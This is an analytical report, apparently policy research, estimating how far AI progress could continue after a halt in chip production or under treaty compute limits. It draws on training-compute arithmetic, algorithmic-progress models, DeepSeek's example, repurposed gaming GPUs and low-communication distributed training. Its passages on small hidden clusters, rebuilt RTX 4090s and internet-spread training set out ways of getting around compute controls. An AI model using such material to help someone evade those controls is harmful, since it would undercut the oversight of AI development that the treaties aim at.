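One H100e can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of that peak, a little below the 50 percent Scher and colleagues assumed for their deadlines, each H100e performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 2.5 × 10²² a year. The table applies that speed to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

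| Chips, H100e | Time to repeat GPT-4 | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 1,250 years |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 1 week |

Repeating the training run of either GPT-4 or Grok 4 would be impractical with 16 chips, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. With 1,000 chips, a group willing to wait could repeat GPT-4's. At the end of 2025, the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100 chips was running, and 1 percent of that could have repeated Grok 4's training run in six and a half to nine weeks. The Colossus 2 data center could do it in five days. A data center just under 100 megawatts, small enough to attract little attention, would need about ten weeks.

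A laboratory with 1 million H100e could train dozens of models of GPT-4's size simultaneously, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Developers with that many chips would not normally use them all on one such model. By the formula, 48 simultaneous runs would take two weeks.

Training runs could also get bigger for a while after a halt. Three months on all of Colossus 2, at the same 40 percent, would come to about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 18 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The largest language-model runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, an 18-fold increase is about two years of growth. OpenAI used to raise training computation about a hundredfold with each numbered generation but did not do so with GPT-5, which is part of the reason there is room for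 growth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that companies kept building data centers while the growth of training runs slowed, so more computing power was available for each run.

### Why real runs would be slower

The times in the table are optimistic, mainly because of the number format. Many developers still train in 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half its 8-bit speed. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their 16-bit peak in the main stage of training, or 7.5 to 17.5 percent of their 8-bit rating. At those speeds, 1,000 H100e would need between 22 months and just over four years to repeat GPT-4's training, and 1 percent of the capacity running at the end of 2025 would need 15 to 46 weeks to repeat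 Grok 4's.

H100s would probably do better than that. Denain and Wu chose a low range because the companies they studied used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links that Nvidia made for China. Training in 8-bit numbers would also help, but in their sample, only MiniMax-M2's developers said they had done this.

Training the newest models also wastes chip time during reinforcement learning, which follows the main stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. It has to write out every attempt before it can learn from it, and writing uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu estimate in their main text that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of peak speed during this writing, but they give 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

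The formula also treats the chips as one machine, so its times hold only for chips with fast links between them. Small clusters can be short of memory for large models. Training normally takes several bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would not fit on 16 H100s.

### The final run is a small part of the work

Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, generated training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for only 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. They estimated shares of 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two much smaller Chinese companies. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

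These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the actual FLOP is probably higher, because experiments get less work out of each chip than a carefully prepared final run does. Three companies are also a small sample. Even so, a group that did the whole job in these proportions would need 4 to 10 times as much computing as the final run alone. With 1,000 H100e, repeating GPT-4 would then take three and a half to eight years instead of ten months.

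People repeating a known result could skip much of this experimentation. Denain and Wu expected companies that lag behind to spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Published methods would still exist after a halt, so a group trying to match GPT-4 would have far less to work out than OpenAI did. A group trying to surpass the best existing model would have to run its own experiments.

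Leading developers also use many of their chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models that year and $2.7 billion running them for customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports, based on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of it. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

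After a halt, a developer could move chips from customers to research, but only once. Based on its 2025 split between the two, OpenAI would double its research computing, and Anthropic would increase its own by about half. Companies used to fourfold annual growth would normally add that much in three to six months. They would also lose the revenue that pays for the chips. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in six months, nearly twice its whole computing bill. A government that took over the chips in a war might accept that loss more easily than a company would.

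### How much progress came from more computing power

People who expect progress to stall after a halt point to the past link between progress and growing computing power, and the record partly supports them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that training runs grew ten-millionfold (seven orders of magnitude) in ten years, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about 22,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth in computing power accounts for about 60 percent of the total gain. The estimate comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that better methods contributed roughly half as much as larger runs.

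The split between the two isn't enough to predict what developers could do with a frozen stock of chips, because they also need computing power to find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to account for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They tracked progress using the time horizon, a measure from the testing organization METR. It is the length of software task that an AI can complete half of the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research computing also grew at a steady rate.

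Whitfill and colleagues describe this with two relationships. A model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by A, a number for how efficient the methods are. And A grows at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments:

Growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is the computing power for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up the search for better methods, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily for long enough, A settles into steady growth too. The time horizon then grows in proportion to computing power, so halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of the horizon.

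Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training computation. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with computation in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope fitted both families well. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmark scores. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

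They also applied the equations to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. The dates depend on a trend line that ends in 2025, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates.

A production halt would be a much harsher change than that forecast. The simple rule of proportion would give no progress at all with zero growth in computing power, but the rule holds only while computing power is growing fast. Going back to the equation above and holding E constant gives slow progress instead:

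A after t years ÷ A at the halt = (1 + λgt)^(1/β)

where g is the yearly growth rate of E before the halt, about 1.39 for fourfold growth. The table uses that value and the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that methods had been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Since λ is uncertain, it shows two illustrative values. With λ at 1, halving the computing power for experiments halves the pace of discovery; with λ at 0.5, it cuts the pace by about 30 percent.

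| Years after the halt | Efficiency gain, λ = 1 | Efficiency gain, λ = 0.5 | Gain if 3.5-fold growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 5 | 6.5 times | 15 times | 525 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 42 times | 276,000 times |

Before the halt, computing power and methods together would have improved a model's effective training about 14-fold each year. By these equations, five years of research on a frozen stock of chips would bring about as much progress as eight months to a year did before. Developers could also make a one-time gain from larger training runs on the chips they already had. These equations are the best quantitative case that progress would slow sharply, but they assume that computing power, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits the search for better methods. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the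 equation, and progress then continues as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

### Could better methods make up the difference?

The yearly fall in the computing needed for a given result is very uncertain, and the newest estimates are higher than the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues cited. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay, lists estimates that include 3-fold a year (with a range of 1.5 to 64), 6-fold (2 to 50) and 20-fold (2 to 200). The essay's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50, though it describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure still, but it tracks the least computing needed to match a level that other models have already reached, which is easier than reaching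 it first. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year and methods kept improving 10-fold a year after it stopped, progress would continue at about 60 percent of its former pace. If methods improved between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, the pace would be between a third and three quarters of what it was.

That calculation assumes that methods would improve just as fast without new chips, and there is some evidence against it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs. To reach the same result, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a modern transformer a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount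 of text it learns from.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls methods like these scale-dependent because they save more compute as training runs grow. If they account for most past gains, much of the apparent progress from new ideas was a few old ones becoming more useful as runs grew, and those gains would end soon after runs stopped growing. Researchers would also have trouble finding new methods of this kind, since they might show little benefit in small tests.

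The experiments are far from conclusive, because the largest used 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in training data, which according to the Epoch AI essay may explain most of the recent gains. Developers now filter and rewrite their data, pay specialist companies for more, and use one model to generate material for another. The essay also reports that AI became more capable in the year before the essay was written, even though training computation grew little. Better data therefore seems likely to keep helping after a halt, at least for a time.

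Some methods also work as well in small runs as in large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted major inventions of the past decade by whether they needed more computing power to be useful, and tested several in small language models. Transformers needed more, but the paper attributes a large portion of the gains to inventions that did not, such as FlashAttention, which arranges a transformer's calculations so that it makes fewer slow trips to memory. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have strong reason to look for more inventions like it. This kind of invention matters most to people with old hardware, because the chip does the same arithmetic but spends less time waiting for memory.

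All these calculations could be wrong if AI systems could do AI research on their own. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Economists of AI describe this feedback with a number called the returns to research, where 1 means that doubling all the research ever done doubles the software's efficiency. Above 1, each doubling of efficiency could arrive sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates fall both above and below 1.

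Whitfill and colleagues assume that runaway progress cannot happen, so their equations can't be used to estimate how likely it is. The Epoch AI essay argues that the estimates of returns to research are wrong in both directions. They use the old figure of 3-fold yearly progress, which makes the returns look too low, and they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes the returns look too high. The essay lowers its author's earlier estimate of the chance of runaway progress, but gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software in a single year. That guess has little data behind it, but it is the main reason to be cautious about concluding that a halt would freeze AI near its present level.

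### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek is the usual example of how much a developer can do with few chips. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. A month later DeepSeek built a reasoning model on V3, called R1, that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative figure ten times higher for o1.

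This many chips would be easy to obtain after a halt. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100e could repeat V3's final training run in about six weeks. At the slowest speed that Denain and Wu considered, the run would take less than eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that outsiders would struggle to detect a site that small. DeepSeek's example therefore supports the fear that small hidden clusters could reproduce capabilities that once needed a giant data center.

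DeepSeek's example is weaker evidence that such clusters could pull ahead. The 2,048 chips did only the final training run, and DeepSeek's experiments took additional computing. When DeepSeek built R1, it also knew that OpenAI had already made a reasoning model, o1, work. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. According to Epoch AI, they found this easier because OpenAI had gone first, just as a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

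In the period that followed, developers with few chips stayed close behind the leaders without overtaking them. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows roughly steady gaps between American and Chinese models, and between closed and freely available ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

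Epoch AI looked at how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference. They could invent better methods faster, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and companies with the most chips developed many of the best-known inventions. They could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy theirs. The most promising way is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI thinks this can cut the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

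Distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If a halt froze the leaders too, laggards could use distillation to narrow the gap, but then it would stop helping them. A shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek's researchers to find more efficient methods, including a form of attention that uses less memory, and other companies could adopt those. But DeepSeek did this while the leaders' computing power was growing fast and their discoveries kept spreading.

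### Models that would survive a halt

Finished models would survive a halt in chip production. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. One such model, Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive, and sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold two copies. Other open models are small enough to run on a personal computer. Epoch AI judged in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that abilities that first appear in the best closed models usually become widely available in less than a year. If that held at the time of a halt, people would keep models about a year behind the best, whatever happened to the companies that made them.

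The closed models would also survive, but only their owners hold the weights. A company that kept its data centers could keep selling access. A treaty could require it to stop or to delete a model, and an attack on its buildings could destroy the copies. Neither would do much about open models, which people have already copied all over the world.

Adapting a model takes far less computing power than making one. DeepSeek's researchers used R1's answers to train smaller models, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of such answers are enough. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a 32-billion-weight model on those answers once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish in 17 hours at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, or in about four days at the slowest speed that Denain and Wu considered. The training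 would use less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval.

The 32-billion-weight copy scored fairly close to R1, but a copy with 1.5 billion weights scored less than half as high as R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the larger copy 72.6 percent and the smaller one 28.9 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Small copies also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a copy a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad range of abilities.

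Researchers could also use surviving models for AI research, having them write code, design experiments and produce training material, or study them for better methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the research speed-up that leading companies got from their own models perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. After a halt, this work would compete with training runs and paying customers for chips. People outside the big companies would have to use open models on whatever hardware they owned.

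## What gaming graphics cards could contribute

In theory, the gaming graphics cards in use around the world can do as much arithmetic as at least 10 million H100s. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games, and that such chips could easily be repurposed to train language models. The cards can do the arithmetic, but their memory, the links between them and their scattered ownership limit what they could contribute.

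### How many cards people use

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, surveys its users' computers every month. Its owner, Valve, last announced its number of monthly users in 2021, when it had 132 million. Carless (2026), in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, estimated 198 million for the second half of 2025. He divided Steam's 31.1 million users in the European Union, a figure Valve must report, by the EU's share of the data Steam sent out, about 15.7 percent. Carless treats the result with caution because internet speeds differ between countries, but a cruder estimate from the number of people online at once came to 210 million.

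Nvidia's RTX cards, on sale since 2018, contain units built for AI arithmetic. Adding up the shares of every RTX model listed in the December 2025 survey on Steam gives about 54 percent of computers:

RTX cards on Steam ≈ 198 million × 0.54 ≈ 107 million

Nvidia's own claim, which TechPorn, a technology site, reported, is more than 100 million RTX computers.

Sales figures from Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, suggest a higher number. TechPowerUp (2024) reported 18.2 million desktop cards for the first half of 2024, or about 36 million for the year at that pace. Shops and PC makers took 44.8 million in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* (2026). They took 24.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of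 12.5 million* (2026). The total is about 116 million desktop cards in under three years.

In the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold 11.25 million gaming GPUs for desktops and roughly half as many, 6.1 million, for laptops and compact PCs. If that ratio held throughout, people bought about 174 million GPUs of both kinds. If sales in 2022 and 2023 matched the pace of early 2024, including them would raise the total to about 280 million.

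That total is an upper limit, since owners have thrown some cards away and left others unused. Such numbers are also uncertain. Peddie's forecast of how many desktop cards people would have in 2029 rose from 152 million in *Global add-in board market* (2025) to 183 million a few months later in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (2026).

### From cards to H100-equivalents

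An RTX card has general-purpose units, which do most of the computation for drawing a game, and tensor units, which multiply the grids of numbers that make up AI models. AI software uses tensor units for nearly all of its arithmetic, and on those Nvidia's H100 is three times as fast as its RTX 4090. Comparing the general-purpose units would wrongly suggest that the RTX 4090 is faster for AI, because its units perform about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the H100's perform 67 trillion.

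Nvidia's advertised AI speeds also need converting. Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia Boasts Premium AI PC Experience With GeForce RTX Cards* gives a range of 100 to more than 1,300 trillion operations a second, and Nvidia now advertises up to 3,352 trillion for the RTX 50 series. The 1,300 figure is for the RTX 4090 and counts skipped multiplications, as Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 does. The 3,352 figure counts skipped multiplications too, and it also counts 4-bit operations, which no consumer GPU supported before the RTX 50 series, according to D5mag's *AI-Driven Gaming Enters a New Era with NVIDIA's RTX 50 Series GPUs*. Matching the definition of H100e requires halving the older cards' figures and dividing the RTX 50 figures by four.

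| Card | Share of Steam computers, December 2025 | Memory, GB | General units, 32-bit, trillion per second | Tensor units, 8-bit, trillion per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 4.07% | 12 | 13 | 102 | 0.05 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.70% | 8 | 15 | 121 | 0.06 |
| RTX 5060 | 1.69% | 8 | 19 | 153 | 0.08 |
| RTX 5070 | 2.28% | 12 | 31 | 247 | 0.12 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.80% | 24 | 83 | 661 | 0.33 |
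| RTX 5090 | 0.36% | 32 | 105 | 838 | 0.42 |

Weighting all the RTX models in the survey by their shares gives an average of about 180 trillion 8-bit tensor operations a second, or 0.09 H100e:

Paper capacity ≈ 107 million × 0.092 ≈ 10 million H100e

The upper limit of 280 million cards would equal about 26 million H100e at the same average speed. The lower figure leaves out AMD's cards and Nvidia's older ones, which have no tensor units and would add little.

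Ten million H100e was half as much as all the AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025, but it would be only a fifth to a quarter of the 45 to 50 million expected by the end of 2026, because gamers replace their cards slowly. The RTX 5070 overtook the five-year-old RTX 3060 as the most common card on Steam only in November 2026, according to *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026). Jon Peddie Research expects yearly graphics card sales to fall to 33.6 million by 2028. According to ITHome's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026), one reason is that AI data centers are buying up memory chips, which makes graphics cards more expensive. A production halt would also prevent most new gaming cards from being made, since TSMC makes the RTX 40 and RTX 50 chips on leading-edge processes.

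A few expensive models account for much of the useful capacity. Based on their Steam shares, there are about 3.1 million RTX 3090s, 4090s and 5090s. Together they provide about 950,000 H100e, more than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Memory, links, electricity and owners

Most gaming cards have between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory. In November 2026, 35 percent of computers in Steam's survey had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21 percent had 12, 17 percent had 16 and 2.3 percent had 24, according to ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

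The 16-gigabyte figure is doubtful. It rose from 8.7 percent in December 2025 to 25.9 percent in July 2026, a jump HotHardware attributed to a quirk of the survey. In November it fell by more than 9 points while the 8-gigabyte share rose by 8. GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie* suggests that Valve changed how it sorts the cards. This is likelier than ITHome's explanation that newer cards were spreading, because gamers do not replace millions of 16-gigabyte cards with 8-gigabyte ones in a single month. Earlier in the year, Valve had admitted that its software misread the memory of some cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026).

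The world's gaming cards have plenty of memory in total. An RTX 3060 has a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic speed but 15 percent of its memory, which it reads at 360 gigabytes a second, about 11 percent of the H100's rate. Like the A100, it is therefore better than its H100e rating suggests for a model small enough to fit on the card. Problems arise when a model has to be spread over several cards.

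Nvidia no longer gives its gaming cards the fast direct link that it builds into its data-center chips. The RTX 3090 could connect to one other card that way, but the RTX 4090 cannot. RTX 4090s in the same computer exchange data through its main circuit board at no more than 64 gigabytes a second (counting both directions), a fourteenth of the speed of an H100's direct link. The RTX 50 series doubles this limit in computers new enough to support the higher speed.

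Electricity limits how many cards one home can run. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. An ordinary American circuit can supply about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for two of these cards and their computer but not for four. Older cards also do less computing per watt. If the average card draws 170 watts, as an RTX 3060 does, 107 million of them would need about 18 gigawatts, not counting the rest of each computer. The 99 data centers on Epoch AI's list draw about 20 gigawatts, including cooling, and hold perhaps 17 million H100e.

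Finally, someone would have to persuade or force owners to give up their cards. Assembling 100,000 H100e would take 1.1 million average cards, or 300,000 RTX 4090s, which is nearly one in five of the RTX 4090s on Steam. A government could buy or seize cards, but most would be a mixture of models with different speeds and amounts of memory. Nvidia's license also forbids using its gaming drivers in data centers, though a government would probably ignore that in an emergency.

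### Fitting a model with 70 billion weights

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights (or parameters) fills 140 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, it fills 35. Running the model also takes a few gigabytes for each user's conversation.

Training a model needs much more memory than running it. In the usual method, the chips hold a 16-bit copy of each weight (2 bytes), a more exact 32-bit copy (4 bytes), the latest correction (2 bytes) and two running averages that keep the corrections steady (8 bytes in total). At 16 bytes a weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes, plus memory for the intermediate results of each step.

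Adapting a finished model takes far less memory. People can store the original weights at 4 bits each, keep them fixed, and train a small set of additional weights, which takes perhaps 45 gigabytes in all for a model of this size. In 2024 the research group Answer.AI showed that two 24-gigabyte gaming cards were enough.

| Task | Memory needed | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | Eight RTX 4090s (192 GB) | Server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
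|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 4 bits | 35 GB or more | Too small | Fits | Fits |
| Run at 16 bits | 140 GB or more | Too small | Fits | Fits |
| Adapt, with original weights frozen | About 45 GB | Too small | Fits | Fits |
| Train every weight | 1,120 GB or more | Too small | Too small | Too small, but two servers would do |

Eight RTX 5070s, which have 12 gigabytes each, would hold the model at 4 or 8 bits but not at 16.

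A single RTX 4090 can still run the 4-bit model if the computer's main memory holds the 11 gigabytes that do not fit on the card. But a home computer typically reads main memory at only 80 gigabytes a second, and reading those 11 gigabytes for every token limits the output to about six tokens a second. Two RTX 4090s could reach at most 29 tokens a second. Each card would hold half of the model and pass only about 16 kilobytes to the other per token, so the slow link between them would hardly matter.

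Training depends heavily on the speed of the link between cards. If a group of cards has to send corrections for all 70 billion weights to another group after each step, it must move 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per correction. Sending that much in one direction takes more than four seconds over an RTX 4090's connection and a third of a second over an H100's.

The arithmetic alone would also be slow. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Eight RTX 4090s, equal to 2.7 H100e, would need more than 12 years at 40 percent of their peak speed, even if they had enough memory. The same cards could adapt the finished model on the 4 billion tokens that distillation needs in about nine days.

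### When people have gathered consumer hardware

In 2010, the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, built a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, 168 graphics processors and 84 servers that coordinated the work. The laboratory rated it at 500 trillion operations a second and put its cost at about $2 million, roughly a tenth of the price of a comparable supercomputer. If those were 32-bit operations, eight H100s could do slightly more.

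The cluster suited work such as processing radar images, which divides into pieces that a console can finish on its own. The consoles were identical and had a single owner, but the project still depended on Sony. In April 2010 Sony released an update that removed the option to install another operating system on the PlayStation 3. The cluster needed that option, so replacements had to be consoles without the update.

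Cryptocurrency miners gathered far more hardware. Until September 2022, Ethereum miners earned money by using graphics cards to guess the answers to puzzles. In the months before that, they made around 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3070 could make about 60 million, so this was equivalent to 15 million of them, although some miners used special-purpose machines. That many cards would have a paper capacity of about 1.2 million H100e. By mid-2023, Epoch AI's count of data-center accelerators, which leaves out the oldest ones, had reached only half of that.

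Cryptocurrency mining shows that a reward can draw millions of cards into one system within a few years. TechPowerUp (2021) reported sales of 12.7 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2021, about 25% more than a year earlier, though gamers were also buying. But the miners' cards never worked together as cards in a training run must. Each card guessed at solutions separately, using 5 or 6 gigabytes of its memory. Miners often connected it to the computer by a single data lane, which carried at most about a gigabyte a second.

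On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no puzzles, which immediately made nearly all of that work worthless. Some miners moved to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, where computing power briefly rose to around 300 trillion guesses a second, then fell back within weeks because the mining rewards were too small to split among so many miners. Many miners sold their cards to gamers, so the Steam figures probably already include some of those cards.

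Only some mining companies turned to AI. Hive, a Canadian company, said it would use 38,000 Nvidia cards from its Ethereum business for other computing, but many were professional models rather than gaming cards. CoreWeave, which also began as an Ethereum miner, became one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, mainly by buying new data-center GPUs. Its experience running large numbers of cards was more useful for this than its mining cards were.

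The closest thing to a program for converting gaming cards to AI use is in China. In October 2023 the United States restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to Chinese customers. Within weeks, the press reported that Chinese workshops were taking apart thousands of the cards. Technicians moved the processor and memory chips to a smaller circuit board and added a slim cooler that blows hot air out of the back. They did this because the original cards are too bulky to fit eight in a server.

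Workshops later doubled the card's memory to 48 gigabytes by fitting memory to both sides of the board. A server with eight of these cards has 384 gigabytes, 60 percent as much as one with eight H100s, but it has a third of the arithmetic speed and still lacks fast links between cards. It can run a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits with room to spare, but it cannot train one by the usual method. Nobody has published a reliable count of the rebuilt cards. If there were 100,000, they would add about 33,000 H100e, or 2 percent of the 1.8 million that Zakaria estimated for chips inside China.

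Workshops could continue rebuilding gaming cards after a halt because the work needs no advanced factory. But they would need suitable memory chips, either from the same few manufacturers that make high-bandwidth memory or stripped from other cards.

### What the cards could do after a halt

Running models is the easiest use of gaming cards. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 12 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, with some room left for the conversation. The 32-billion-weight copy of DeepSeek's R1, which scored close to the original on mathematics, takes 16 gigabytes at that precision and fits on a 24-gigabyte card. About 2.9 percent of Steam computers, or nearly 6 million machines, had graphics cards with 24 gigabytes or more in December 2025. Governments could not easily find them all, and their owners could generate training material for other models with each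 card working alone.

Gaming cards can also run small AI experiments. An RTX 3060 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could complete the largest training run in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in seven hours. MIRI's concern about better methods applies to these cards, because millions of people could still test new ideas under a ban on large clusters.

Gaming cards would matter less to MIRI's limits on training. Matching the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s would take 48 RTX 4090s, which would need more than 21 kilowatts to run. One RTX 4090 would take over a year to reach the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP.

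Gaming cards are a poor substitute for data centers in training large models. 2,400 RTX 4090s have enough raw computing power to repeat GPT-4's training run in a year, but even in a single building they would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. Owners linking their cards from home over the internet would have much slower connections still.

The biggest open models are also hard to run on gaming cards. At 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill the memory of 21 RTX 4090s. Some newer consumer machines have more memory. In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced RTX Spark, a chip for PCs with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, which it said could run models with 120 billion weights. If a halt came in late 2026, factories would have had only a few months to make these machines.

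## Whether scattered hardware can be pooled

Several groups have trained language models on computers in different cities or countries, connected only by the internet. The largest finished run, in early 2026, produced a model with 72 billion weights with about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4. Its participants used data-center servers, not gaming cards. Engineers have found ways around most of the delay from slow internet links, so a shortage of good chips will probably limit future runs before bandwidth does.

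### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When many chips train one model, each group of chips usually holds its own copy of the weights and works on a different batch of text. By the end of each step, each group has computed one correction for each weight. The groups average their corrections and apply the average, so they start the next step with identical copies. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second.

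The 140 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 70 billion weights come to 1,120 gigabits, which take about 19 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit line. A 400-gigabit link, a common speed between H100 servers, takes 2.8 seconds, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second takes more than five hours.

A training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per correction, each exchange over a 60-megabit line would take eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

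### Exchanging less often

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It cuts the number of exchanges by letting each group train alone for a while. One round has five steps:

1. Every group starts from the same weights and takes its own share of the text.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives the total change it made during the round.
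4. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the starting weights, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and begin the next round from the result.

With M groups, the average in the fourth step is:

Average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all groups of (starting weights − group's new weights)

Simply averaging the groups' weights, without momentum, gives a noticeably worse model. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups training with momentum did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Spread over 500 training steps, the 19-minute exchange on a 1-gigabit line averages 2.2 seconds per step.

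The chips still sit idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that exchanges the weights in portions, at different times, while training continues. This spreads out the traffic between groups, and a group can use each merged portion a few steps late with little harm. According to Epoch AI, this version needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training if the groups also shrink each number they send to 4 bits.

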